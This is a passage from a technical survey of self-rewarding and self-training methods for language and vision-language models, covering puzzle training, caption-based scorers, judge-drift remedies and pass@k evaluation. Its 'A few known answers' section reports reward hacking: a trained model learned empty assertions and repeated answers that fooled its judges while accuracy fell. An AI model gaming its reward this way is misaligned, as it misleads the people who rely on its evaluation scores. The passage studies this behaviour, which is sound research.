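| Contrastive | 69.27 | 61.90 | 61.78 |

Rotation and position helped most with ordinary questions. The contrastive puzzle lowered the MMBench score, and on questions about relations in nature it cut accuracy from 64.25% to 36.87%. Guo and colleagues suspected that the puzzle was too easy, and when they altered the views more strongly, its MMBench score rose to 77.89. But harder versions of rotation and jigsaw lowered their scores. Training on all four puzzles together gave a score of 78.77, lower than training on rotation or position alone.

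These gains call for some caution because the roughly 4,000 training samples came from MMBench, so the model trained on the benchmark's images, though not on its answers. One gain also looks unrelated to the content of the puzzles. With every puzzle, including the contrastive one, accuracy on questions about how the people in a picture are related rose from 38.37% to between 81.40% and 88.37%. None of the puzzles teaches anything about families or colleagues, so training may have removed some obstacle to answering, such as a tendency in how the model responded to these questions.

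The larger 7-billion-parameter model gained much less. Its MMBench score rose from 86.37 to at most 87.73, and its SEED-Bench score from 74.70 to at most 75.56. This model's detailed MMBench results for position and contrastive are identical in all 20 categories, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake.

Xie, Tonioni and colleagues (2026), in *SSL-R1*, trained on different images, making about 591,000 puzzles from 118,000 MSCOCO photographs, and tested more widely, on 13 benchmarks. Their rotation puzzle shows the original picture beside the rotated one, so the model doesn't have to guess which way is up. In patch ordering, the model rearranges nine shuffled patches. In the other three puzzles, it matches six numbered points between an image and a distorted copy (correspondence), picks the view that comes from the same image as a reference (similarity), or chooses the piece that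 fills a hole (inpainting).

The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model. DA-2K tests the judgement of depth, and V* tests the search for small details.

| Training puzzle | Average of 13 | MMVP | DA-2K | V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.87 | 43.33 | 51.89 | 76.44 |
| Correspondence | 57.00 | 49.33 | 58.17 | 76.96 |
| Patch ordering | 56.79 | 50.00 | 54.06 | 77.49 |
| Rotation | 56.67 | 52.67 | 53.58 | 76.44 |
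| Similarity | 56.47 | 47.33 | 53.58 | 76.96 |
| Inpainting | 56.33 | 48.67 | 54.40 | 81.68 |
| All five | 58.31 | 54.67 | 61.70 | 80.63 |

The benefits partly match the skills the puzzles exercise. Matching points between two views improved depth judgement most, while finding the piece that fits a hole improved the search for details. Losses were small. Inpainting, for instance, lowered the score on MME-RealWorld, a set of questions about high-resolution scenes, from 42.68 to 42.16. Training on all five puzzles raised the model's score on every benchmark, but by less than half a point on three. The 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 58.91 to 62.75, so this time the gain didn't shrink with model size.

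The two studies differ on whether combining puzzles helps. Xie and colleagues found that it did, but they trained for 2,000 steps on combinations and only 1,000 on single puzzles, so some of the benefit may come from longer training. On MMBench, rotation raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score by 7.39 points in the earlier study but only 1.37 in the later one, where the same model's starting score was higher (77.15). The smaller gain is probably the better guide to results when the training images don't come from the benchmark.

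### Solving the puzzle without seeing better

A correct label guarantees only that the model learns to solve the puzzle. Xie and colleagues tested each trained model on all the puzzles, and their rotation results show how narrow this learning can be. Training on four angles raised accuracy on them from 18.64% to 99.70%. On a version with eight angles, 45 degrees apart, the model scored 49.82%. Half of those angles were the ones it had practised, so it would score about 50% if it recognised those and never identified the others. Its accuracy at ordering nine patches stayed at zero.

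Some of the improvement on the puzzles may not involve vision. The untrained model did worse than random guessing on several of them, including rotation, which suggests that it often failed to respond in the required way. Training on any one puzzle also raised accuracy on the easier similarity task from 50% to at least 88%. Learning to follow puzzle instructions and getting better at comparing images would each explain part of this. A run that rewarded only the format of the response would help to separate these two explanations.

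The gains on MMVP and DA-2K suggest that perception improved somewhat, since those benchmarks test visible details and depth. But the puzzles leave much of an image's content untested. A program can rotate the four-stripe shoe, cut it into patches or hide part of it without any record of how many stripes it has. The model can often solve those puzzles from the shoe's outline, so it may still count three stripes.

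### Scorers trained on altered captions

A program can construct something closer to an ordinary answer by changing one fact in a human-written caption. Li, Fan and colleagues used such pairs to train the linear scorer described earlier. For image $x$, prompt $q$ and answer $y$, the score is

$$s(x,q,y) = w^\top\,\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t \in y} h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the frozen model's internal state at token $t$, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Training changes only the weights $w$, 2,048 numbers for the 2-billion-parameter model. The program may swap a colour, number, size or position, attach the end of another caption, shuffle and drop sentences, or replace the caption with one from a different image.

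Because the underlying model stays frozen and a program makes the pairs, the scorer can't drift. What it learns depends heavily on the alterations, though. In an idealised version of the training, the best possible score is

$$s^*(x,q,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y \mid x,q)}{\bar{q}(y \mid x,q)} + C$$

where $p$ is the probability of the text among the originals, $\bar{q}$ is its probability among the altered captions, and $\beta$ and $C$ are constants. A high score therefore means that a text doesn't resemble the altered captions. It doesn't directly measure how accurate the text is.

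A constructed task can be too easy. Li, Fan and colleagues trained the whole model using only captions from other images as rejected answers, and it picked the right caption 99% of the time in training. On Multimodal RewardBench, it then agreed with people on 55.9% of pairs, slightly below the 56.3% obtained from the untrained model's likelihoods. The model only had to recognise the topic in training, but topic is rarely enough to tell which of two answers about the same image is better.

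The choice of pairs also affects a scorer's strengths, and a single benchmark can fail to show this. The team trained one scorer on alterations that barely changed CLIP similarity and another on those that changed it most. The two scorers agreed with people on 59.7% and 60.3% of the Multimodal RewardBench pairs used in this comparison. On VL-RewardBench, however, the first reached 72.0% on hallucination and 63.4% on reasoning, while the second reached 78.4% and 56.8%.

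A scorer's rank on VL-RewardBench did not predict how well it picked the best of 16 answers. The 8-billion-parameter model's scorer ranked slightly higher on that benchmark than the 2-billion-parameter model's. But on hard questions where the majority vote was often wrong, the larger model's scorer beat voting by 7.2 points and the smaller model's beat it by 10.8. On MathVista and MMMU, where the most frequent answer was more reliable, voting beat the scorers by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

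The same approach works for judging generated images. A program changes the prompt, for example from a black motorcycle to a purple one, and an image generator renders both versions from the same random seed. In a test, scorers chose among 12 images for each of 160 difficult prompts, and an object detector checked whether the chosen image matched the prompt. A random choice passed 76.5% of the time. Scorers trained on altered prompts did 2.5 points better, about the same as CLIP, while a scorer trained only on captions did 6.5 points worse than random. Training on the detector's labels for the generator's own images brought a gain of 5.4 points, but the same detector was then used for both training and testing.

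### Programs that write and answer questions

Heakl and colleagues use programs to produce questions similar to those people ask. In their method, VQS, the vision-language model first turns an image into a structured record. For a photograph, the record lists objects with their attributes, positions and relations. For a chart, it is a table of values. Hand-written templates then create a question from the record and compute the answer using operations such as filtering, counting, comparison and arithmetic.

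For the umbrella chart in the previous section, the record would list each month's sales, and a template could compute the difference between April and March as 65 − 40 = 25. The subtraction is reliable, but the sales figures come from the model's own reading of the image. If the model misread April's sales as 55, the program would return 15.

VQS keeps a question only if it passes three checks:

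1. The model confirms every fact that the template used, one short claim at a time.
2. A copy of the model without the image gets the computed answer in no more than half of four attempts.
3. The solver, the copy that will train on the question, gets the computed answer in some but not all of eight attempts.

Checking one fact is probably easier than approving a whole answer, which is what the solver does in RISE. But the same model creates the record and checks it, so it may confirm its own misreading. The record can also be incomplete. If a photograph shows two mugs and the record lists only one, the listed mug does exist, but a count of one is wrong.

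The record-making model also trains on its own output. It writes four records per image, and VQS keeps the one with the largest share of confirmed facts if that share is clearly above the average of the four. Omitting something from a record doesn't lower its share, so this method favours short, safe records. VQS requires at least four facts to limit this. The process produced 4,792 training examples from 12,000 images.

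The human evaluation that found 76% of majority-vote labels correct also found 94% of computed answers correct. Each method generates its own questions, so some of the difference may come from differences in question difficulty.

The solver then trains with GRPO on the computed answers. The table gives the change in average score over ten benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3-VL. VisPlay rewards majority-vote answers, EvoLMM rewards agreement among samples, and VISE rewards consistent boxes.

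| Method | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisPlay | +0.26 | −0.23 | +0.21 |
| EvoLMM | +0.32 | +0.19 | +0.28 |
| VISE | +1.01 | +1.04 | +0.66 |
| VQS | +3.18 | +2.32 | +2.43 |

VQS improved scores on all ten benchmarks at every model size, but unevenly. MMMU and ScienceQA account for about half of the total gain at 2B and 8B and about two thirds at 4B. Both include many questions that require reading a figure and combining several facts, the skills the templates train. On SEED-Bench, the gain was less than half a point at every size. Three rounds of training raised the smallest model's average gain from 3.18 to 3.84 points, so repeated training on labels derived from the model's own records didn't cause a collapse in that experiment.

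### Extra information for a teaching pass

Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, use self-made facts about an image as a hint for a second copy of the model. The student copy receives the image and a question that the model wrote, and produces an answer. The teacher copy processes the same answer with extra information $z$ in its prompt. Training then moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's:

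$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D(p_t \,\|\, q_t), \qquad p_t = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I, x, y_{<t}), \qquad q_t = \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid I, x, z, y_{<t})$$

Here $I$ is the image, $x$ is the question, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the student's $T$-token answer before token $t$. $D$ grows with the difference between the two distributions but is bounded, so one unusual token can't dominate the update. The teacher's weights $\phi$ are a running average of the student's weights $\theta$.

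The extra information can be a detailed caption or a list of objects with their positions, both generated by the model. A program compares the centres of the objects' boxes to work out relations such as "left of" and "above". Suppose the question is what stands to the left of a book, and the student gives "lamp" a probability of 0.6 and "mug" 0.3. With the relation "mug left of book" in its prompt, the teacher might give "mug" 0.8, and training would move the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

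This helps only if the hint is right. The model answers each question again on recoloured, rescaled and cropped versions of the image, and the filter keeps only questions whose new answers agree with the original one. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that this tests consistency, not correctness. If the model describes the four-stripe shoe as having three stripes in every version, the filter misses the error, and the teacher may reinforce it.

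The team trained two sizes of Gemma 4 on unlabelled photographs. VQAv2 is a large set of questions about everyday images.

| Extra information | VQAv2, E2B | POPE, E2B | VQAv2, E4B | POPE, E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 49.1 | 83.2 | 55.9 | 85.2 |
| Caption | 54.0 | 83.9 | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| Object positions | 55.7 | 85.1 | 59.6 | 87.4 |
| Both | 56.0 | 85.0 | 59.2 | 86.6 |

For the smaller model, E2B, using both kinds of information raised VQAv2 accuracy by 6.9 points. Object positions alone produced nearly all of that gain, and for the larger model they worked slightly better than using both.

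The models' POPE accuracy rose because they answered "yes" more often and so missed fewer real objects, not because they hallucinated less. With object positions, the larger model correctly identified 86.4% of the objects that were present, up from 78.0%. Half of POPE's questions concern absent objects, so the accuracies imply that it also wrongly reported about 12% of those as present, up from about 8%.

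It is also unclear how much of the VQAv2 gain came from the hints, because the image experiments don't include a comparison with training without any extra information. In the team's text-only experiments on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, such training still raised accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 10.2 for the full method.

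## Ways to slow the drift of self-made labels

When labels have to come from the model because no program can supply them, developers can still change the training loop. They can discount labels that change between rounds, take labels from several models or from one that changes slowly, limit how much each update alters the judge, or show the judge some known answers. The direct tests of these remedies used text-only models, although several vision-language methods use similar techniques.

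Slowing drift does not necessarily correct a judge that was wrong from the start. If a model wrongly labels "three stripes" as the better answer in the first round, a remedy that keeps later labels close to earlier ones will preserve the error. Using several models can reverse the label only if they disagree about it, but checking it against a known answer can reverse it directly.

### Discounting labels that change between rounds

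A self-rewarding loop has to pick a winner even when two answers are equally good. The resulting label is little better than a coin toss, but DPO trains on it as firmly as on a clear one. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, suspect that such labels explain why small text models stop improving after a few rounds. Their remedy weakens the link between a doubtful label and the update:

1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt.
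2. The current model and the previous round's model each rank the answers. They score an answer by how much training has raised its log-probability, which is $h(y)$ in the DPO loss, because small models often struggle with judging prompts.
3. The method estimates a consistency rate $C$ from how well the two rankings agree.
4. The model trains on each pair in both directions, with weights that depend on $C$:

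$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\ell(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\ell(y_l, y_w)$$

Here $\ell(y_w, y_l)$ is the DPO loss for one pair, with the chosen answer first. If $d$ is the input to its logistic function, the combined loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = C$. With $C = 1$, this is ordinary DPO, which keeps pushing the two answers apart. With $C = 0.75$, training stops pushing them apart at $d = \log 3 \approx 1.10$, and with $C = 0.5$, it pulls the model towards no preference between them.

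CREAM adds modest overhead, since it only has to keep the previous model and score every answer with it. Zhu and colleagues tested the method independently on their safety questions. Llama-3.2-3B, which had collapsed under the plain recipe, ended with an answer quality of 56.4% with CREAM, compared with 45.4% without it. Its fidelity, the share of its verdicts that match the oracle's, was 56.3% compared with 44.4%. Both scores were still below the model's starting values of 88.6% for quality and 71.8% for fidelity.

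CREAM can also improve a model's answers without protecting its ability to judge them. In one stress test, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B mainly on questions where its verdicts disagreed most with GPT-5's. CREAM raised final answer quality from 74.5% to 80.2%, but fidelity was 70.5%, compared with 74.4% under the plain recipe.

The consistency rate can't detect an error that both models make. Successive models differ by only one round of training, so they probably share most of their mistakes. If both rank "three stripes" above "four stripes", $C$ is high and the wrong label keeps nearly its full weight in training. CREAM therefore filters out near-ties much better than confident errors.

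Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, use a longer memory. They train a text model to judge pairs of answers, not to write them. For each pair, the model produces $K = 8$ critiques, each with a verdict $y_j$ of −1 if the first answer is better and +1 if the second is. The method adds the average of these verdicts to the average of the labels from earlier rounds:

$$\hat{y}^{(n)} = \text{sgn}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} y_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \hat{y}^{(i)}\right)$$

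The printed formula divides the second sum by $n-1$, which is impossible in the first round, so the version above is presumably intended. A verdict gets a reward of +1 if it matches the new label and −1 if it contradicts it. If the two averages cancel, the label is 0 and the pair gets no reward.

Suppose five of the eight verdicts favour the first answer, which gives an average of −0.25, and the earlier labels were +1, +1 and −1, which average 0.33. The sum is positive, so the label favours the second answer even though most of the current verdicts favour the first. This keeps a temporary swing from changing the label, but it also preserves old mistakes. If the initial label was a wrong +1, the record averages 1, and the label stays at +1 unless all eight verdicts oppose it. Even then the sum is zero, so the label can't reverse until a later round. Meanwhile, training rewards the verdicts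 that repeat the error.

On average across five judging benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 68.6% before training, 69.5% after training on current votes alone, and 70.3% after training that also used the record of earlier labels. Qwen3-8B scored 70.9%, 71.7% and 72.2%. The record added 0.8 points for the smaller model and 0.5 for the larger one, with almost no overhead, because it stores only one label per pair per round.

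A second reward favors critiques that resemble the model's other critiques of the same pair, as measured by a separate embedding model. Adding it brought the averages to 71.0% and 73.5%, above the 69.8% and 72.5% that Liang and colleagues obtained with human preference labels. For the smaller model, most of the gain came from JudgeBench, which counts a verdict as right only if the model still picks the correct answer when the two answers are swapped. Its score fell by about a point on two of the other four benchmarks.

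### Several judges, or a slower one

When a model votes on its own answers, its confidence determines its reward. Tan and colleagues weaken this link with an ensemble, in a method called RLER. Two copies of the same starting model answer each question eight times, and the method pools the 16 answers. If $\bar{p}(a)$ is the pooled share of answer $a$ and $a^*$ is the most common pooled answer, the reward is

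$$r(a) = (1-\alpha)\,\bar{p}(a) + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[a = a^*]$$

The last factor is 1 for the winning answer and 0 for any other. The weight $\alpha$ is the ensemble's confidence in the winner, computed from the shares and the probabilities the copies gave to their tokens. So the reward is close to a majority vote when this confidence is high and closer to the plain shares when it is low.

In the four-stripe example, suppose the first copy answers "three" five times and "four" three times, while the second answers "three" twice and "four" six times. The first copy's own vote would reward the wrong count, but in the pooled vote "four" leads by nine to seven. If $\alpha$ equals the pooled share for "four", 0.5625, then "four" gets a reward of about 0.81 and "three" about 0.19. However, the copies start with identical weights, so if the language prior misleads one, it will usually mislead the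 other.

Tan and colleagues train the copies on different questions to make the copies differ. They also discard some samples before each update, keeping fewer of the winning answers when the ensemble's uncertainty is high. After training, they merge the copies into one model, which takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) weakens the same link in three versions. The first takes labels from the model's answers to an analogous question, the second takes them from a teacher copy that changes more slowly than the model in training, and the third combines both. A common way to make such a teacher is a running average of the student's weights:

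$$\phi \leftarrow m\,\phi + (1-m)\,\theta$$

$\phi$ stands for the teacher's weights and $\theta$ for the student's. With $m = 0.99$, the teacher needs about 69 steps to cover half the distance to a student that has stopped changing. A brief change in the student therefore barely affects the labels, but the teacher eventually picks up a lasting error in full. Setting $m = 1$ gives a frozen judge, which keeps its original errors.

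Tan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B to compare the methods on competition mathematics. The last column gives the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Training | Average accuracy, % | Solved in eight attempts, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Votes of one model | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| RLER, two copies | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Known answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

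RLER closed about three quarters of the gap between voting and known answers. It preserved more variety than voting, though the trained model still solved fewer problems in eight attempts than it had before training. On the arithmetic problems that Tan and colleagues generated to rule out memorised test questions, four copies of a smaller model reached 71.5%, compared with 57.4% for voting and 93.2% for known answers. The ensemble therefore closed only about two fifths of the gap. Pooling the votes without RLER's other components gave 67.6%, which was most of the improvement over voting.

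The benefit of the ensemble grew at first and then shrank. In the mathematics experiment, the pooled vote was more accurate than the average copy by 0.5 points at the start of training, 4.9 points two fifths of the way through and 2.1 points at the end. The copies still gave different answers at the end, but pooling them corrected fewer errors than it had earlier in training.

Two copies need about twice the memory of one. Total computation may fall slightly, because RLER discards about a quarter of the samples before the update. With the total number of samples fixed, four copies reached 37.6% and eight reached 37.2%, so adding copies mainly increased memory use.

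Some of these ideas already appear in training with images. For Gemma 4, Sick and colleagues used a teacher that is a running average of the student. They also used a filter that compares answers across altered copies of an image, which is similar to the use of analogous questions in *Co-rewarding*. Their experiments varied the teacher's extra information but not how quickly it updates, so they don't show whether a slowly updated teacher reduces drift. For visual mathematics, Wu and colleagues used a frozen judge and limited its effect on the reward. An ensemble of vision-language models with different image encoders might correct more errors than copies of one model, because one encoder may keep a detail that another loses.

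### Protecting the judge inside shared weights

The projection method of Zhu and colleagues lets the model keep judging itself but removes part of any update that would change its verdicts. It targets the link between learning to answer and judging:

1. Before training, the model answers 16 sample questions. These question-answer pairs, called probes, stay fixed and need no correct verdicts.
2. At the start of each round, the method computes a verdict score for each probe, which is the log-probability of a positive verdict minus that of a negative one. The gradients of these scores show which changes to the weights would alter the verdicts most.
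3. At every training step, the method splits the proposed change to the weights, $\Delta$, into a part that lies in those directions and a part that doesn't. It then removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the first part:

$$\Delta' = \Delta - \alpha\,QQ^\top\Delta$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the probe gradients. Zhu and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.5$.

Suppose that only the first weight in the earlier two-weight model affects the verdicts. Wrong labels produced the answering gradient (−0.4, 0.8), which made the judge worse. Projection changes this gradient to (−0.2, 0.8), which halves the harm to the judge and leaves the rest of the update unchanged. But it would also change the gradient from good labels, (0.6, 0.8), to (0.3, 0.8), which would halve the improvement in judging.

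On Llama-3.2-3B, projection raised final answer quality from 45.4% to 84.4% and fidelity from 44.4% to 67.9%. Both results are still below the model's starting values, so it would have been better left untrained. Projection greatly slowed the decline, but the model's own judgments were still too poor to learn from. The three stronger models improved without projection, and adding it lowered their final answer quality by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

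In the stress test, Zhu and colleagues compared projection with simpler remedies, using training questions chosen because the model judged them badly. The "smaller steps" version limited updates to the same size as in the projection run but left their direction unchanged. The "random directions" version removed the part of each update that lay along directions unrelated to the verdicts. The figures show answer quality after three rounds.

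| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, % | Qwen-2.5-7B, % |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.9 | 86.6 |
| Smaller steps | 79.4 | 67.3 |
| Random directions | 79.9 | 66.2 |
| Projection | 85.2 | 81.7 |
| Frozen judge | 87.7 | 79.4 |

Projection beat both controls, so its benefit doesn't come only from learning more slowly. It did worse than a frozen judge on one model and better on the other, and neither method prevented a decline. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

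The method can't separate harmful changes to the judge from useful ones. Zhu and colleagues used oracle labels to examine the part of Llama-3.1-8B's third-round updates that the method had removed. In ordinary training, about 45% of that part, measured by squared size, would have improved the judge, and 40% would have made it worse. In the stress test, the shares were 15% and 76%. This explains why strengthening the protection by raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1 added 0.3 points of answer quality in the stress test but took away 1.4 points in ordinary training.

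With 16 probes, the method made each round 2.4% longer and needed 4.2 GB more graphics memory and about 13 GB more main memory. Under the same kind of pressure on the training questions, adding projection to CREAM raised answer quality by 1.6 to 24.7 points, depending on the model and test.

The probes have to resemble the task. Safety probes raised answer quality by 10.7 points in the safety stress test but by only 2.8 points when the same model trained on general knowledge. A vision-language version would probably need probes with images, including some that require counting or comparing positions. Otherwise the projection might preserve the judge's general verdicts about style but let it get worse at checking details.

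### A few known answers

Protecting the judge doesn't stop training from shifting the answers towards ones the judge wrongly scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained the text model Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school mathematics. After each solution, the current version of the model was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching training on known answers.

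When the researchers continued training well past that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic. They contained empty claims that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times. This made the judge more likely to output "Yes" without making the solution right.

Fixed judges, in this case frozen SmolLM3 and Gemma 3 models, had the same kind of weakness, and accuracy peaked and then declined. Rentschler and Roberts also averaged the verdicts of the current model and three frozen models from different developers. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model found phrases that most of the judges accepted. The ensemble was more varied than the copies in RLER, which suggests that variety among judges delays exploitation but doesn't rule it out.

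The remedy that worked was to include the correct answer in the judging prompt for a small share of the training questions. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the prompts had known answers and declined only slightly when 1% did. However, these answers take work to obtain, and the loop then relies partly on outside labels.

The researchers suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness. But the method never trains the judge directly on verdicts, so the reward's scale may also explain part of the effect. Suppose the judge is shown the correct answer and gives a wrong solution only a 0.001 probability of "Yes". The reward is then about −6.9, compared with nearly 0 for a correct solution. On an ordinary prompt, a flattering phrase that raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.5 to 0.99 increases the reward by only 0.68. A few prompts with known answers can therefore push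 the model strongly towards correct solutions.

Two vision-language methods already use known answers throughout training. SIMA includes a reference answer in every judging prompt, and Vision-SR1 checks every final answer against a known one. Neither paper tests how few known answers would be enough, and 1% may not be enough for images. The phrases that fooled the mathematics judges worked on almost any question, so penalising them on a few prompts could discourage them everywhere. But a miscount caused by a familiar logo is tied to particular images, and a known answer about a different picture may not correct it.

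## How to tell a real gain from an apparent one

Training in a self-rewarding loop optimises the reward, so the reward tends to rise whether or not the answers improve. Suppose seven of nine sampled answers give the four-stripe shoe three stripes and the other two give it four. A majority-vote reward then averages 0.78, while accuracy is 22%. If training makes all nine answers three, the average reward rises to 1 and accuracy falls to zero. Reward can also track accuracy at first and diverge from it later, as it did in the mathematics experiment of Rentschler and Roberts.

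Checking the labels helps but can miss a collapse. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained the text model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and rewarded answers that matched the majority vote. In one run, the share of correct votes rose from 77.9% in the first round to 85.1% in the second, and the votes became more unanimous. The update based on these better labels then cut accuracy on a separate test from 29.5% to 9.0%. The model had begun to repeat itself endlessly, and 96% of its responses reached the length limit.

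An independent measurement needs test questions that the loop never trains on, and a judge or a set of known answers that training can't influence. The prompt and the length limit must be the same before and after training. The measurement also needs an estimate of how much the score varies when the model hasn't changed.

### Gains from a model that never trained

Xu, Yan and colleagues estimated the noise by running a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B through the same evaluation as the trained versions. Any gain or loss in the frozen copy must be noise. Its results form the null, the values to expect when nothing has changed.

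When the frozen copy answered each of 200 problems once per evaluation, it appeared to learn six problems and lose nine between two evaluations, even though it always chose the most probable next token. Most of these changes came from the server processing requests in batches. In a separate test, sending one request at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. Estimating each problem's success rate from 128 random samples left one apparent loss and no gains.

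Chance produced larger apparent gains when the claim was that a model had gained a new ability. One rule counts a problem as newly solvable if the untrained model fails in all 128 samples and the trained model succeeds at least once. By this rule, the frozen copy appeared to gain 7 of the 25 AIME problems it had failed, although its weights had not changed. This can happen because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a $0.99^{128} \approx 28\%$ chance of failing all 128 samples, and a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128.

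Requiring two successes removed all seven cases, but this was partly luck. The study's eleven separate evaluations of the untrained model allow 110 before-and-after comparisons, and across these the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of the unsolved problems as newly solvable. Training on majority votes gave 4.8%, no more than the noise. A noise estimate from a single comparison can therefore mislead too, and in this study the estimate became stable only with about nine evaluations.

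The team then pooled the eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 samples per problem, and tested whether the trained model solved each problem more often than chance would explain. When they substituted any one of the untrained model's evaluations for the trained model's, the test showed no gains. The table gives results for three rounds of fine-tuning on selected answers, with repeated runs separated by commas. The last column covers the 22 of 60 AIME problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 samples.

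| Training answers | Change in accuracy, points | Rarely solved problems improved |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers that match the majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Own answers that match the known answer | +1.8 | 2 |
| Correct answers from a larger model | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |
| None (frozen copy) | – | 0 |

The larger model's answers clearly produced real gains. Voting produced some real gains too, but mostly on problems the untrained model already solved more often. Average accuracy fell in one of the three voting runs. On the ten problems the untrained model never solved, the evidence was inconclusive even for the larger model's advantage.

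Some losses were also real. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty for the model, training on its own correct answers raised average accuracy by 5.6 points in one run. In the same run, the model lost 106 problems it had previously solved, compared with typically 8 for a frozen copy. A model trained on majority votes lost 88. The team chose these problems to make losses visible, so the counts don't measure the normal rate of forgetting. The experiments also covered only one text model and three rounds, so they don't show whether longer self-training could add ability.

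### Pass@k and the question of new ability

A higher score can mean that a model gives right answers more often on questions it could already sometimes answer, or that it can now answer new ones. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right, helps to separate the two. If each sample is right with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Since $p$ is unknown, researchers draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones and use an estimate that *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) gives as

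$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass@$k$ is the chance that $k$ picked at random from $n$ samples include a correct one. With 2 correct samples out of 64, pass@32 is about 0.75.

If half the shoes in a test have the usual three stripes and half have four, training on majority votes makes the model count three stripes more often on both kinds.

| | Right on three-stripe shoes | Right on four-stripe shoes | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
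|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| After training | 90% | 0.5% | 45.3% | 57% |

Pass@1 rises by almost 13 points, although the model has nearly stopped giving the right count for the altered shoes. Before training, a set of 32 samples would have an 81% chance of including that count, compared with 15% afterwards. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to questions at the edge of what the untrained model can answer.

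If pass@1 rises while pass@k at a large $k$ stays level or falls, training has mainly made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses this test and counts an ability as new only when the model solves problems it previously could not solve with the same large number of samples.

By that standard, the self-training results so far mostly show concentration. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, trained Gemma 3 4B on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The model judged each of its answers several times, and the team kept only those with fairly consistent verdicts. Over three rounds, pass@1 rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%.

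The model also got better at judging answers. On a set of 100 answers, half of them right, it judged 55% correctly before training and 72% after one round. Its labels didn't drift, but self-training still didn't expand the set of puzzles it could solve. Training with known answers also still worked better. When the model trained on easy puzzles and then harder ones, it reached 44.8% with its own labels and 53.3% with known answers. The gap nearly closed for the 12-billion-parameter model, which reached 52.8% by revising its answers in response to its own criticism and 53.6% with known answers.

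Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short text-editing programs, on only those of its own programs that passed an exact check. After two rounds, pass@8 on the easier test set had risen from 46.0% to 53.0%, but pass@64 had fallen from 68.0% to 61.5%. The untrained model did better at 64 samples in all four repeated runs, on both the easier and the harder set. Every program used for training was correct, so wrong labels can't explain the loss of variety.

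The same pattern appears in a vision-language model trained on known answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems and tested it on MathVista and MathVision with the multiple-choice questions removed. The trained model did better with few samples per problem, but the untrained model overtook it with many. In their text experiments, training on a stronger model's answers raised pass@k across the whole curve, which fits the results for the larger model in *Phantom Gains*.

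However, reinforcement learning can sometimes teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports on a vision-language model trained to solve mazes using rewards that could be checked. The untrained model solved none of the mazes with at least five steps or two turns, even with 512 samples. The trained model solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes. With so many samples, luck is a less likely explanation than it was for the single successes in *Phantom Gains*. But the rewards didn't come from the model's own judgement, so this isn't evidence that self-made labels can do the same.

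Guessing can also inflate Pass@k on questions with few possible answers. A model that guesses a stripe count at random from 1 to 10 has about a 97% chance of being right at least once in 32 samples. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the samples are right. With τ at 0.2 and a large number of samples, random guessing would score almost zero. The 5% success rate on altered shoes in the example could also come from guessing, in which case training removed some lucky answers and no real ability. Reading the reasoning behind a sample of correct answers helps to show whether they were guesses. When Yue and colleagues did this for eight of the hardest visual problems, they found at least one sound line of reasoning for seven of them, both before and after training.

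### Measures specific to images

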